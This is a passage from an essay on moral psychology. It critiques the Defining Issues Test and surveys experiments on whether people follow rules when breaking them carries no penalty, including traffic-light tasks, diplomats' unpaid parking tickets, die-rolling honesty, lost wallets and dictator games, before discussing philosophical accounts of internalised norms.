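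It is odd that a test people might take to measure goodness ranks the loving father so low. Rest and colleagues define "personal interests", the category at the bottom of the scale, to include both prudence and affection for particular people. A respondent who says he is moved by the hungry children therefore gets no more credit than one who worries about Mustaq getting caught. The shopkeepers' rule treats these motives as separate terms, concern for others and fear of sanctions. Rest and colleagues defend their grouping by limiting their claims to "macromorality", meaning how strangers can organise a fair society. They say that research in Kohlberg's tradition is less useful for understanding everyday kindness.

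Scores rise steeply with education. In the first trial of the revised test, 14- and 15-year-olds averaged 20.5 on N2, new university students 30.6, final-year students 40.4, and graduate and professional students (mostly trainee dentists) 53.3. Across larger samples, from early secondary school to doctorates, education accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in scores. The University of Alabama's *About the DIT* adds that professionals in political science and philosophy scored so high that Rest used them to anchor the top of the scale. These people may reason best about justice, or the test may reward a way of talking about justice that people pick up in university departments, much as Woodley suspects intelligent people pick up the opinions their surroundings reward.

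### Answering as a radical

Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone (1983) suspected that the test was measuring political views. They had students complete it once as themselves and once as they thought a conservative or a radical would. Left-wing students scored higher on principled reasoning than moderate and right-wing students when answering as themselves. But the moderate and right-wing students' scores rose significantly when they answered as a radical.

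Kohlberg's theory treats a low score as a sign that someone has not yet developed the higher forms of reasoning, and people who lack an ability can't show it on a test by pretending to have it. The right-wing students could apparently pick out the principled considerations when they had a reason to, so at least part of the gap came from their preferences rather than their understanding. Emler and his colleagues concluded that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by and large one and the same thing". *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies* (Narvaez, Getz and colleagues, 1999) quotes that passage and then disputes it.

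If people can raise their scores by answering as someone else would, the test is also open to socially desirable responding, though perhaps less than one would expect. When McGeorge (1975) asked students to fake good and bad scores, they could easily lower their scores but not raise them. Wanting to look moral therefore doesn't seem to be enough to raise a score, and it probably helps to know whose morality earns high scores.

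In one of several replies from Rest's group, *What does the DIT measure?*, Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999) accept that new instructions can shift the scores, but say this is no direct evidence about what the test measures under the usual ones. This is a fair point, since a doctor can learn something from how a healthy man normally walks even if the man can limp on request. But the doctor would be wrong to conclude from a voluntary limp that the man couldn't walk properly, and it would likewise be wrong to treat every low score as a lack of ability.

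Rest and colleagues' second reply is that principled reasoning isn't exclusive to the left. They count the libertarian Robert Nozick as postconventional, along with conservative and communitarian philosophers, and the item about private property earns no points although many radicals would agree with it. They say politics and moral judgement are correlated but different, like height and weight. However, they exclude theories that base moral duty on a claim to know God's will. A believer who reasons from scripture will tend to score low, however good the reasoning is, because the scale favours appeals to ideals that everyone can debate. There are respectable arguments for that preference, but it is a position about morality, not a neutral standard of skill.

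Narvaez and colleagues also tested whether moral judgement and ideology carry separate information. They gave questionnaires to members of two churches in the same neighbourhood of Minneapolis–Saint Paul, one liberal and one Baptist, and analysed the 96 complete sets of answers. DIT scores, political identity and religious fundamentalism each helped to predict people's views on matters such as abortion, free speech and gay rights. Together they had a multiple correlation of 0.79 with those views, accounting for about 62% of the variation. So DIT scores add information beyond where people place themselves between liberal and conservative. But the outcome was another set of opinions, and the questionnaire's designer had chosen its controversial items because they best separated a group known for defending civil liberties from a group that defended them selectively. It isn't surprising that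 people who rank rights highly on one questionnaire support them on another.

Han (2023), in *Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test*, checked a short version of the test for bias with more than 1,400 students at a university in the American South. Han compared people from different political and religious groups who had the same estimated level of moral reasoning, and found no item that favoured any group to a degree that mattered in practice. This is good evidence against bias in a few items, but weaker evidence against bias in the test as a whole. Han estimated each person's level from the same items, so the comparison would not detect a bias towards liberals that every item shared equally.

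### Does the test add anything to verbal ability?

The considerations in the DIT are short and abstract, and a reader has to tell fragments of serious arguments from impressive-sounding nonsense. People who are good with words should do well even if they have no special moral insight. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?*, tested this in two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5% of ability. These teenagers outscored both their peers of average ability and university freshmen four or five years older. Their lead seemed to come from verbal ability rather than any other psychological trait measured. The studies failed to confirm that the test measures something distinct from verbal ability, and the paper advised other researchers to measure verbal ability alongside the DIT.

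A gifted 13-year-old has had little experience of institutions, competing duties or serious loss. If such a child reaches a university student's score by reading well, a high score is poor evidence of moral maturity in the ordinary sense. But this was a very unusual group, and reading ability may explain less of the scores of other people.

The wider evidence suggests a weaker link. Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning*, combined 43 studies that used the DIT. They found an average effect of 0.24 for academic ability, from 18 studies with 6,992 people, and −0.07 for political orientation, from 14 studies with 12,814. The effects for religiosity and personality were indistinguishable from zero. If we read the 0.24 as a correlation, academic ability accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores, so other factors could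 account for much of the rest.

These averages don't settle either dispute. The measures of academic ability included university grades, which also reflect diligence, and correlations with ability tend to be weak among students. Corcoran and colleagues also cite a study in which Raven's matrices, the visual puzzles from the Warwick experiments, did not predict DIT scores. That fits the suspicion that the scores depend more on verbal ability than on general reasoning.

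The figure of −0.07 for politics is harder to reconcile with earlier work. Rest and colleagues themselves reported correlations of 0.40 to 0.65 with political attitudes. Part of the difference may come from what is counted as "politics". In the trial of the revised test, DIT scores correlated at about 0.5 with support for civil liberties, while no two of the predictors (DIT score, fundamentalism and conservatism) correlated above 0.28. The DIT's questions are closer to people's views on the rights of accused criminals than to the labels they choose for their politics. Narvaez and colleagues also drew their list of political correlations from 37 statistically significant results, which leaves out studies that found no significant correlation.

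Rest and colleagues argue that the DIT should be judged on the whole pattern of evidence. Scores rise during university and after courses in which students discuss dilemmas, and they predict understanding of moral arguments, policy views and some kinds of conduct. Citing a review of more than 20 studies, they say the scores predict these outcomes beyond what verbal ability or political attitudes can explain. If so, Sanders and her colleagues went too far in suspecting that the DIT is only a vocabulary test. But most of these outcomes are things people think or say, and it matters most whether a test of moral reasoning improves predictions of conduct.

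### From judgement to action

Rest and colleagues report that 32 of 47 measures of prosocial behaviour and professional decision-making had a statistically significant link with DIT scores. The University of Alabama gives the number as 37. The count doesn't show how strong the links were, and even a weak link can be significant in a large enough sample.

Augusto Blasi (1980) reviewed research on moral reasoning and behaviour, mostly from before the DIT was common. About three-quarters of the roughly 75 studies found a relationship between the two. The evidence was clearest for delinquents, who reasoned at lower stages than other young people, and clear but weaker for honesty and altruism. The delinquency finding is the least convincing, because delinquents also tend to have lower verbal scores, as in the Dunedin Study, and weaker verbal ability could have lowered their moral-reasoning scores.

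Blasi found that people at higher stages of moral reasoning were better at holding to their own judgement when others disagreed, but found little support for the idea that postconventional reasoners resist social pressure any better in their actions. We would expect this if the interviews recorded how people think about rules much better than how much they would give up to act on their conclusions.

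In Rest's model, moral behaviour requires a person to notice that a situation raises a moral question, to judge what would be right, to want to do it more than other things, and to carry it through. According to Western Sydney University's summary, the P score covers only the second of these, the judging. A researcher who uses the score as a measure of moral character is therefore claiming more for the test than Rest, its inventor, did.

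Ethics professors are a useful test of how far judgement leads to action, because they practise moral reasoning for a living. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed 198 of them, along with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother, answering students' emails and other everyday matters, and checked some of the answers against records or direct observation. The ethicists held stricter views on some questions, but they did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of them.

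Meat is the most striking case, because ethicists were much more likely than professors outside philosophy to condemn eating it but only slightly less likely to report eating it. Regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad according to 60% of ethicists, 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of ethicists said they had eaten some at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors outside philosophy.

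Schwitzgebel (2009) also checked library catalogues, hoping to find a measure that didn't depend on what people said. Recent ethics books that mainly specialists borrow were about 50% more likely to be missing than comparable books in other areas of philosophy. Nobody knows who took them, so this is weak evidence about how professors behave.

All the professors were highly educated, so the comparison measures the effect of extra expertise, not of moral reasoning in general. Ethicists might also have behaved worse if they had studied something else. Moral argument can change what people buy, at least for a while. In a controlled study, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned some students in large philosophy classes to read and discuss an argument against eating factory-farmed meat. Meat fell from 52% to 45% of their campus food purchases, but stayed at 52% among students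 who had discussed charity instead. Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, which would explain why ethicists can adopt stricter moral opinions but still follow their colleagues' norms.

The gap looks wider in people with psychopathy, whose traits often go with offending. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy volunteers. Some involved killing one person by hand to save several others, and some involved causing the death at a distance, such as by throwing a switch. All three groups showed the same pattern of judgement, rating the hands-on killings less acceptable. Cima and her colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

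Their evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The dilemmas didn't measure whether offenders cared, and an offender who cares a little may still act before thinking, so poor self-control could explain some of the same conduct. With only 14 psychopathic offenders, they could also have missed a moderate difference in judgement.

James Blair (1995) asked offenders whether various acts would still be wrong if the rules allowed them. Most people say that hitting someone would still be wrong but talking in class would not. The psychopathic offenders treated both kinds of act as wrong regardless of the rules, and Blair suspected that they were trying to show that they had learned the rules. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) told 109 prisoners how many of the listed acts most people considered wrong even without a rule, so that calling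 everything wrong would no longer make a good impression. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, although IQ and some individual psychopathic traits did.

A person with a high DIT score can very probably follow an abstract moral argument, distinguish it from nonsense and rank it above an appeal to self-interest. That knowledge can improve conduct, as it would for the impatient shopkeeper who learned how much harm overcharging does. But the score doesn't show how much they care about the harm, or what they would sacrifice for a rule, because respondents risk nothing by their rankings. The risks of prison and starvation in the dilemma fall on Mustaq Singh and his family.

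## How do people behave when breaking a rule carries no penalty?

People give up nothing by deciding that Mustaq Singh should leave the food alone. To find out what they will give up for a rule, researchers have to set up a situation where people lose something substantial by obeying it and face no penalty for breaking it, roughly as Gyges' ring removed the penalty for him.

### A red light with no traffic

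*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports a series of experiments, nearly all online, with 14,034 participants in total, using an adapted version of Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's traffic-light task. Each participant moves a circle across a screen to a red light and then on to a finishing line. They start with $1 and lose five cents for every second they take. The light turns green after 12 seconds. The experimenters explain that people earn the most by moving as fast as possible, and that the rule is to wait for green. According to the supplement, people who waited typically earned 35 cents and people who went early earned 85, so obeying cost them 50 cents.

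Gächter and colleagues consider four motives for obeying a rule. Three are already in the shopkeepers' formula: respect for rules (r), concern for others (w·h), and material incentives (the penalty for breaking the rule and the gain from breaking it). The fourth is social expectations. People may want to do what they think others do, or what they think others consider right, even when nobody will know. The formula doesn't represent this motive well, because a sanction requires somebody to impose it and r covers only people who would obey whatever others thought.

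In the basic version, participants act alone and anonymously. Going early harms nobody and brings no penalty, so the only reasons to wait are respect for rules and social expectations. 70% of participants waited. Among those who first had to answer two questions about how much each choice would earn, 58% waited. Some of the 70% therefore probably hadn't noticed what waiting cost them, like the confused players in public-goods games, but most people still waited after working it out.

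When the experimenters replaced the traffic light with a cross above a grey waiting area, 60% of participants waited, the same share as among students who did the traffic-light task in a laboratory in Nottingham. This suggests that habits from real roads don't explain much of the waiting.

In a 2021 attempt to repeat the result online, only 25% of participants waited. Gächter and colleagues distrust that figure, because 60% of the participants seemed to be disguising their internet addresses and 40% said they had done a similar task before. Of those with experience, 15% waited, compared with 32% of newcomers. Bad data seems a more likely explanation than people learning with practice that nothing happens to those who go early, because in the main experiments, people who did the task three times in a row waited more often the second and third times than the first.

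### Respect for the rule or for other people's opinions?

Even a pointless rule creates expectations. Outsiders who read the instructions typically guessed that 60% of people would wait, and 90% of the outsiders thought most people would call going early inappropriate.

To measure how much these expectations matter, Gächter and colleagues asked new participants to choose in advance whether to wait or go early in five scenarios, which ranged from almost nobody disapproving of going early to almost everybody disapproving. Each participant's earnings depended on their choice in the scenario that matched the result of an earlier survey. 35% chose to wait when almost nobody disapproved, compared with 56% when almost everybody did. Other participants chose for scenarios that varied how many people obeyed the rule, and the share who chose to wait ranged from 28% to 56%.

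Some people waited whatever the scenario. In this experiment and a later one combined, about 22% waited regardless of how many people disapproved, and about 23% waited regardless of how many others waited. Gächter and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound on respect for rules, since people who respond to others may also have some respect for the rule itself.

The figures could also be too high. Each participant answered only one set of questions, and someone who waits regardless of disapproval might still stop after learning that nobody else waits. A participant who wants to please the experimenter would also wait in every scenario. Gächter and colleagues reply that a rule is a demand somebody makes, so the wish to do as the experimenter asks is what they meant to study. Their reply is reasonable if we want to know why people obey, but it doesn't separate respect for a rule from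 deference to whoever announced it.

Seeing other people break the rule made participants less likely to follow it. In another experiment, participants watched replays of up to six earlier participants while they decided. One rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered obedience by about 8 percentage points. When all six went early, 55% of participants still waited, compared with 77% of those who saw nobody.

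Waiting also takes patience, which complicates its use as a measure of respect for rules. People were about 3 percentage points more likely to wait for each extra point they gave their own patience on a 0-to-10 scale. Patience was also associated with fewer convictions among the Stockholm boys. Agreeable people waited very slightly less often than others, so the task doesn't seem to measure general niceness.

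### Adding a donation and a penalty

In a final set of experiments, Gächter and colleagues added the missing motives one at a time. First they promised a $1 donation to the Red Cross, which they cancelled if the participant went early. Then they kept this arrangement and added a 10% chance that the computer would check, and anyone caught going early lost all their earnings from the task. In the last version, they raised the chance to 90%.

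With a 10% chance of a check, going early earns 0.9 × 85 = 76.5 cents on average, compared with 35 for waiting. With a 90% chance, it earns only 8.5 cents.

| Version of the task | Average gain from going early | A purely prudent player | Share who waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody affected, no penalty | 50 cents | goes early | 55% |
| Donation at stake | 50 cents | goes early | 61% |
| Donation, 10% chance of penalty | 41.5 cents | goes early | 62% |
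| Donation, 90% chance of penalty | −26.5 cents | waits | 78% |

The first two rows differ only in the donation, so the increase of about 7 percentage points comes from concern for the people the Red Cross helps, or at least from not wanting to deprive them. The weak penalty added almost nothing, which fits prudence, because people still earned more by breaking the rule. The strong penalty made waiting the profitable choice and added about 16 points.

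If everyone were purely prudent, though, the last column would show 0% in the first three rows and 100% in the fourth. More than half the participants waited even when waiting only lost them money, and 22% went early despite a 90% chance of a penalty. Some of those 22% may have been gambling on the 10% chance of avoiding it. In the version where people chose for each scenario in advance, about 6% broke the rule every time, even with the strong penalty, and Gächter and colleagues wonder whether they were being defiant.

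The 7-point increase may understate how much people care about others. Because 55% were already waiting, the donation could change the behaviour of only the other 45%, and it changed about 15% of them. Somebody who respects rules and also cares about the Red Cross counts only as a rule-follower, because the rule came first. If the experimenters had begun with the donation and added the rule afterwards, they might well have attributed more of the waiting to concern for others.

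The donation was also a small and distant benefit. Under the shopkeepers' formula, a participant with no respect for rules would give up 50 cents to save $1 for strangers only if their w was at least 0.5. People who are kinder than average could have a lower w than that.

The advance choices suggest that the donation mattered more than the 7 points imply. About 26% of participants in these experiments waited whatever others thought or did when there was no donation, compared with 39% when there was one. Having their own reason to obey seems to have made people depend less on what others did.

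### Diplomats' parking tickets

The traffic-light experiments involved only fifty cents, and every participant knew that researchers would look at the results. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) avoids both limitations by studying diplomats parking in Manhattan.

Until late 2002, New York could put tickets on the cars of United Nations diplomats but had no way to make them pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002 they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, typically across somebody's driveway or business entrance, so unlike jumping the light on the screen it inconvenienced a real person. Then the city gained the power to take away the diplomatic plates of repeat offenders. Here are the unpaid tickets per diplomat per year for a few of the 149 countries:

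| Country | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Norway | 0 | 0 |

With no chance of a penalty, a purely prudent diplomat would park wherever it was convenient. Many did, but some countries' diplomats had no unpaid tickets over five years. Diplomats from countries that experts and investors considered more corrupt tended to have more unpaid tickets, though the simple correlation was only about 0.18. After adjusting for the size of each country's mission, Fisman and Miguel estimate that moving from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's would cut unpaid tickets by about 80%.

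There were many exceptions. Kuwait had the worst record despite a better-than-average corruption score, while Colombia and Ecuador had worse scores and no unpaid tickets. Turkey also had no unpaid tickets, but its diplomats often parked illegally and paid the fines.

Poverty isn't a good explanation for the pattern, which remained when Fisman and Miguel controlled for national income. The pattern also appeared in tickets issued far from the UN in the middle of the night, when few diplomats can have been parking for work.

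Once the city could remove diplomats' plates, unpaid tickets fell by about 98%. The fall was nearly as large when Fisman and Miguel included paid tickets, so diplomats were parking illegally less, not just paying more of their tickets. National norms and personal values can hardly have changed that much in a few weeks. Whatever kept the Norwegians honest, most of the other diplomats' illegal parking depended on there being no penalty.

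Diplomats also collected more tickets the longer they stayed in New York. The proportional rise was steepest for those from the least corrupt countries, although they started from very few. That extra rise was no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with their own earlier record. Newcomers may have parked legally out of prudence until they learned that nobody would make them pay. Or they may have followed the example of colleagues who ignored tickets, as some participants followed others at the red light. In either case, someone who kept driveways clear out of concern for the owners would have had no reason to change.

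Diplomats who got few parking tickets may have feared punishment at home, though Fisman and Miguel found little evidence of this. They searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking violations, most of them about the general problem. Diplomats with early tickets didn't leave New York any sooner than others, and a former city commissioner recalled that missions rarely, if ever, punished anyone for tickets. Ambassadors could still have warned their staff privately. Fisman and Miguel accept that if such pressure mattered, the tickets reflect what each country tolerates rather than the diplomats' personal values.

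Nobody tested the diplomats' intelligence, so the parking records can't show whether the link between IQ and crime would persist without police. But countries choose UN staff for similar education, language skills and experience, and these fairly similar people had anywhere from no unpaid tickets to hundreds.

### Rolling a die in private

In *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth*, Ruffle and Tobol (2016) had 427 Israeli soldiers each roll a die out of sight and report the number to a coordinator. Each point reported earned the soldier half an hour's early release from the base on Thursday, so a reported six was worth three hours.

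Nobody can say whether a particular soldier lied, but honest reports from a large group should average 3.5. Soldiers who scored 52 or more on the army's entrance assessment averaged exactly 3.5, while those who scored below 52 averaged 4.21. The assessment includes schooling and, for men, an interview that partly tests honesty, so it isn't a pure measure of intelligence.

Ruffle and Tobol therefore repeated the experiment in a Jerusalem shopping mall with 156 civilians, who earned 10 shekels a point (about $2.60). They gave the civilians a short version of Raven's matrices and three trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. Of the 40 people who got nine or fewer of the 12 matrices right, 47.5% reported a six. One in six would have done so honestly. If x is the share of people who rolled something else and claimed a six anyway, then

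0.475 = 1/6 + (5/6)·x

and x is 0.37. More than a third of those with something to gain from claiming a six appear to have done it. Among people who got 11 or 12 matrices right, only about 11% reported a six.

That last figure is lower than chance would predict. The high-scoring soldiers also reported too few sixes, 12% instead of the expected 17%, which is unlikely to be luck. Some of them may have rolled a six and reported a lower number. Ruffle and Tobol point out that comrades would see a soldier leaving three hours early and might take him for a cheat. If so, part of what looks like honesty among the high scorers was concern for their reputation, which led a few of them to lie by reporting less than they rolled.

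The link with test scores remained among the civilians, even though they had no comrades watching them leave. Ruffle and Tobol suggest that abler people thought harder about the less obvious consequences of cheating, such as being caught on a concealed camera or having to see themselves as cheats. They may also have been quicker to recognise a test of honesty and apply the usual norm. Fear of cameras would be prudence and applying the norm would be norm compliance, and neither requires abler people to care more about others.

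Ruffle and Tobol cite a conflicting experiment by Fosgaard and colleagues, in which people who did better on the same trick questions were more likely to cheat. In their own die task, the gain from lying is obvious, but the costs take some thought. Ruffle and Tobol acknowledge that when the opportunity to cheat is hidden, cleverer people may be more likely to find it.

The civilians also answered questions about how honest they were. Their answers didn't predict the die rolls they reported, which is one more reason to be wary of surveys about morality.

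### Lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested the honesty of people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Research assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, police stations and similar places in 40 countries. Each time, they told the employee at the counter that they had found the wallet in the street, then hurried off. Each wallet was transparent and held a shopping list, a key and business cards with an email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

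Employees contacted the owner of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the experimenters also used wallets containing $94.15. The reporting rate in those countries rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with $94.15.

Most people didn't expect this. In a sample of 299 people, only 18% predicted that reporting in the United States would rise with the money, and the average prediction was a fall from 73% to 55%. Academic economists did better, with 29% predicting a rise, but they still predicted a slight fall on average.

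The shopkeepers' formula makes the same mistake if we treat respect for rules as a fixed amount. Let m be the money in the wallet, k the value of the key to its owner and c the trouble of writing an email. The employee reports the wallet when

w·(m + k) + r ≥ m + c.

Each extra dollar adds w to the left side and 1 to the right, so more money should mean fewer reports unless employees care about a stranger's money at least as much as their own. For reports to rise, r has to grow with the money. For someone with w = 0.25, r has to grow by more than 75 cents for each extra dollar, or about $60 between the smaller sum and the larger one.

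Cohn and colleagues think that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and that the dislike grows with the amount of money they would be keeping. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money.

The key matters to the owner but is useless to anyone else, so including it separately tested concern for the owner. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money and a key than one with the same money and no key. This is unusually clear evidence that people act out of concern for a stranger.

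Security cameras, bystanders and state laws on lost property explained little of the difference in return rates between wallets with and without money. Nor did people expect a bigger reward for returning more money. The employees may still have been protecting themselves, since a member of the public had handed them the wallet at their workplace. Someone who found the same wallet on an empty street would have less to worry about.

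Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, suggests that the employees may have been copying the stranger, who had apparently just decided not to keep the wallet. The assistants who played the stranger all behaved the same way, so copying doesn't immediately explain why the money mattered. But handing in $94 sets a more impressive example than handing in a wallet with no money.

### Choosing not to know

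The employees could see exactly what the owner had lost. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang gave people a chance to avoid knowing how their choices affected someone else. In the ordinary version of their dictator game, option A paid the dictator $6 and the partner $1, while option B paid each of them $5. About three quarters chose B. Giving up $1 so that a stranger gets $4 more makes sense for anyone who values a stranger's dollar at least a quarter as much as their own (w ≥ 0.25).

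In the other version, dictators still knew that A paid them $6 and B paid them $5, but they didn't know what the partner would get. The partner's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case A was better for both. Dictators could find out for free before choosing.

Anyone who would have picked B out of concern in the first version ought to look. Choosing A without looking gives the dictator $6 and the partner $3 on average, which is worth 6 + 3w to the dictator. A dictator who looks can take A when it suits both and B when it doesn't, for an average of $5.50 and $5, worth 5.5 + 5w. Looking is at least as good whenever

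5.5 + 5w ≥ 6 + 3w, or w ≥ 0.25,

which is the same threshold as before. So about three quarters of dictators should have looked. In experiments like this one, only about half do, and those who stay ignorant choose A more often.

The result held when other experimenters made finding out exactly as much effort as not finding out, so laziness alone doesn't explain it. About a quarter of dictators therefore seem to be generous when they know the partner will suffer, but prefer not to know. Simple concern for the partner doesn't easily explain this, because the partner gets $1 either way. The behaviour fits better with a norm against knowingly being mean, or with a wish to feel fair. Feeling fair may be easier in a group. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* argues that people can keep up a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it.

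The half who did look are evidence in the other direction, because they chose to find out when doing so could only give them a reason to give up a dollar.

### Is anyone ever unobserved?

Explaining most of this behaviour as prudence requires supposing that people never quite believe a promise of anonymity, and in the traffic-light task their suspicion would have to be strong. If a participant feared that the experimenter would punish going early by withholding both the 85 cents and the 50-cent participation fee, they would have to put the chance of this at 0.50/1.35, or at least 37%, for waiting to be worthwhile. It is hard to believe that more than half of the participants were that suspicious, particularly when an announced 10% risk of losing their earnings made almost no difference.

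Online workers also have approval ratings to protect, which could make them more cautious. But the students in Nottingham had no such ratings and waited about as often, so prudence alone can't explain the waiting. Respect for rules and social expectations are the obvious alternative explanations, though whether either counts as a moral value is a separate question.

Smaller doubts about anonymity are harder to dismiss, and they are a particular problem for studies of intelligence. Kanazawa and Fontaine thought that brighter people defect more because they understand that nobody will find out, whereas one of Ruffle and Tobol's explanations for why brighter people cheat less is that they suspect somebody might find out. Both could be true of different people or different experiments. But if high and low scorers differ in how far they trust the experimenter, a difference in their honesty may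 reflect only that difference in trust.

Experimenters can reduce the problem by making reports anonymous. Ruffle and Tobol mention a version of the die task by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi in which even the experimenter couldn't tell who had reported what, and the reports hardly changed. The people rolling the die still knew what they had rolled, however, so anonymity couldn't rule out that they told the truth in order to think well of themselves.

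## Is following a norm for its own sake a value?

A soldier rolls a die in private, gets a two, and reports it truthfully because he would think less of himself if he lied. He has made a norm of honesty his own, and it seems odd to say that he merely complies with it and doesn't value honesty. If most people absorb the norms around them in this way, norm compliance is one way of having moral values, and measures of compliance also measure values.

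### How norms become goals

Aristotle would have had some sympathy with this objection. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he argues that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn by building, so compliance can grow into virtue. A child who shares at first because a parent insists can come to enjoy sharing through practice. Aristotle treats pleasure as a sign that the training has worked, so someone who resents refusing a third helping isn't yet temperate. A just person must also choose just acts for their own sake and from a settled character.

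The economist Herbert Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, gives an evolutionary account of internalised norms, which people enforce on themselves through shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem. Someone who has internalised truth-telling tells the truth even when lying would benefit them more. For Gintis, such norms change people's goals and not just their beliefs about how to reach them, so an internalised norm can be a final goal.

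Gintis's model explains why people might have evolved to absorb norms at all. Many of the norms that parents teach, such as washing and working hard, benefit the child who follows them. Children can't easily sort these from norms that mainly benefit others, so altruistic norms "hitchhike" on the useful ones. Suppose an altruistic norm reduces its followers' fitness (roughly, their number of surviving children) by a fraction s. In the basic model, the norm can persist once it is common if

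s < γ,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pressure to adopt it from outside the family, such as from schools, churches and gossip. A norm that costs 5% of fitness would survive with γ at 0.3.

This inequality does not include the norm's benefit to other people. A norm of feeding strangers and a norm of dangerous displays of strength would survive equally well within a group if they put their followers at the same disadvantage. Gintis accepts this and uses competition between groups to explain why most norms are helpful. In his simulations of 256 groups, no group with a harmful norm survived, but he had assumed that such norms directly reduce a group's growth.

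In *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich (2011) propose that people have an evolved "norm psychology", a set of abilities and motives for learning, obeying and enforcing local rules. Young children can infer a rule after seeing an action once, and they object when someone else breaks it. When adults cooperate or punish in the locally normal way, their brains' reward circuits respond much as they do to money. This is decent evidence that compliance can be rewarding in itself, though the circuits might be responding to expected approval or to a partner's good luck.

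Chudek and Henrich agree with Gintis about which behaviours can become norms. Punishment and reputation can sustain any equally burdensome behaviour, whether or not it helps anybody, and some societies have kept up customs as damaging as deforming infants' skulls. So the theories that best support the objection also predict that people can sincerely value following a harmful norm.

### Caring about doing right and caring about people

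The philosopher Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), distinguishes two meanings of "she wants to do what is right". Carbonell's *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish* (2013) explains the difference with an example from James Dreier about a woman called Kalista. On the *de re* reading, Kalista wants to keep her promises, feed her children and help an injured stranger, all of which happen to be right. On the *de dicto* reading, she has a single general desire to do whatever is right, which she could have without knowing what that is. With this desire, she would want to beat up homeless people if she came to believe that doing so was right.

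Smith thinks good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their families and friends. He calls caring only about doing right as such a fetish. Driving illustrates his objection. If Americans started driving on the left tomorrow, a sensible driver would switch too, without caring about the left side for its own sake. That is fine for a traffic convention, but we expect a driver who hits an animal to care about the animal.

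Carbonell replies that the two motives can work together. Suppose a man's wife is drowning and he can reach her only by driving his boat through twenty swimming children. His love for her moves him to go, and a general wish to do right gives him a reason to stop and think. Zhang (2021) argues that acting even partly on the general wish is fetishistic. Carbonell's example makes that hard to accept, since most of us would rather the man had such a wish. However, Lerm (2024) says in *What is moral fetishism?* that philosophers writing about praiseworthy action have lately moved from Kant's emphasis on duty towards the view that good people respond to whatever makes an action right.

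How the general wish to do what is right affects behaviour matters more for measurement than whether the wish is a vice. It leads people to act on their beliefs about right and wrong, many of which they get from their community. Kalista could disagree with her neighbours, but if she trusts them about morality, her conduct will change when theirs does.

Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, draws a different distinction, between *sympathy* and *commitment*. Your concern about torture is sympathy if hearing about it makes you sick, and commitment if it doesn't make you feel worse off but you think it wrong and are ready to act against it. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes Sen as saying that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Economists had usually assumed that people choose what makes them better off. Sympathy fits that assumption fairly easily,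 because helping the victim also relieves the helper. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, adds that Sen's sympathy can be either a feeling or a motive for action, so someone could feel sick about torture and do nothing.

Sen's distinction supports the objection, because someone who gives up their own welfare for a norm isn't merely being prudent. But that person needn't be committed to the people affected. For example, a man who sacrifices his career to report a neighbour for hiding refugees may be as committed as the neighbour is.

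### Values as dispositions

Another way to defend counting compliance as a value is to deny that there is any separate value behind it. On this view, valuing honesty is just being disposed to choose honestly, and questions about a person's "real" motives are confused. Some economists similarly treat preferences as a summary of choices.

However, a disposition includes what would happen in situations that may never arise. A wine glass that nobody has dropped is still fragile, while a plastic copy with the same history is not. Two people who have never lied can differ in the same way. Even if values are only dispositions to choose, a record of good behaviour doesn't establish what the person would do in other circumstances.

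### Changing the norm

The obvious test is to change the norm and see whether a person's conduct tracks the norm or the welfare of those affected. Even if nobody were ever punished, three people might always tell the truth for different reasons. One cares about the people affected, another does whatever her community currently approves of, and the third has absorbed a rule of honesty so thoroughly that he would keep it anywhere.

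| | Honesty approved, truth helps | Lying to outsiders approved, truth helps | Honesty approved, truth leads police to a refugee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about those affected | tells the truth | tells the truth | lies |
| Follows current approval | tells the truth | lies | tells the truth |
| Has absorbed a rule of honesty | tells the truth | tells the truth | tells the truth |

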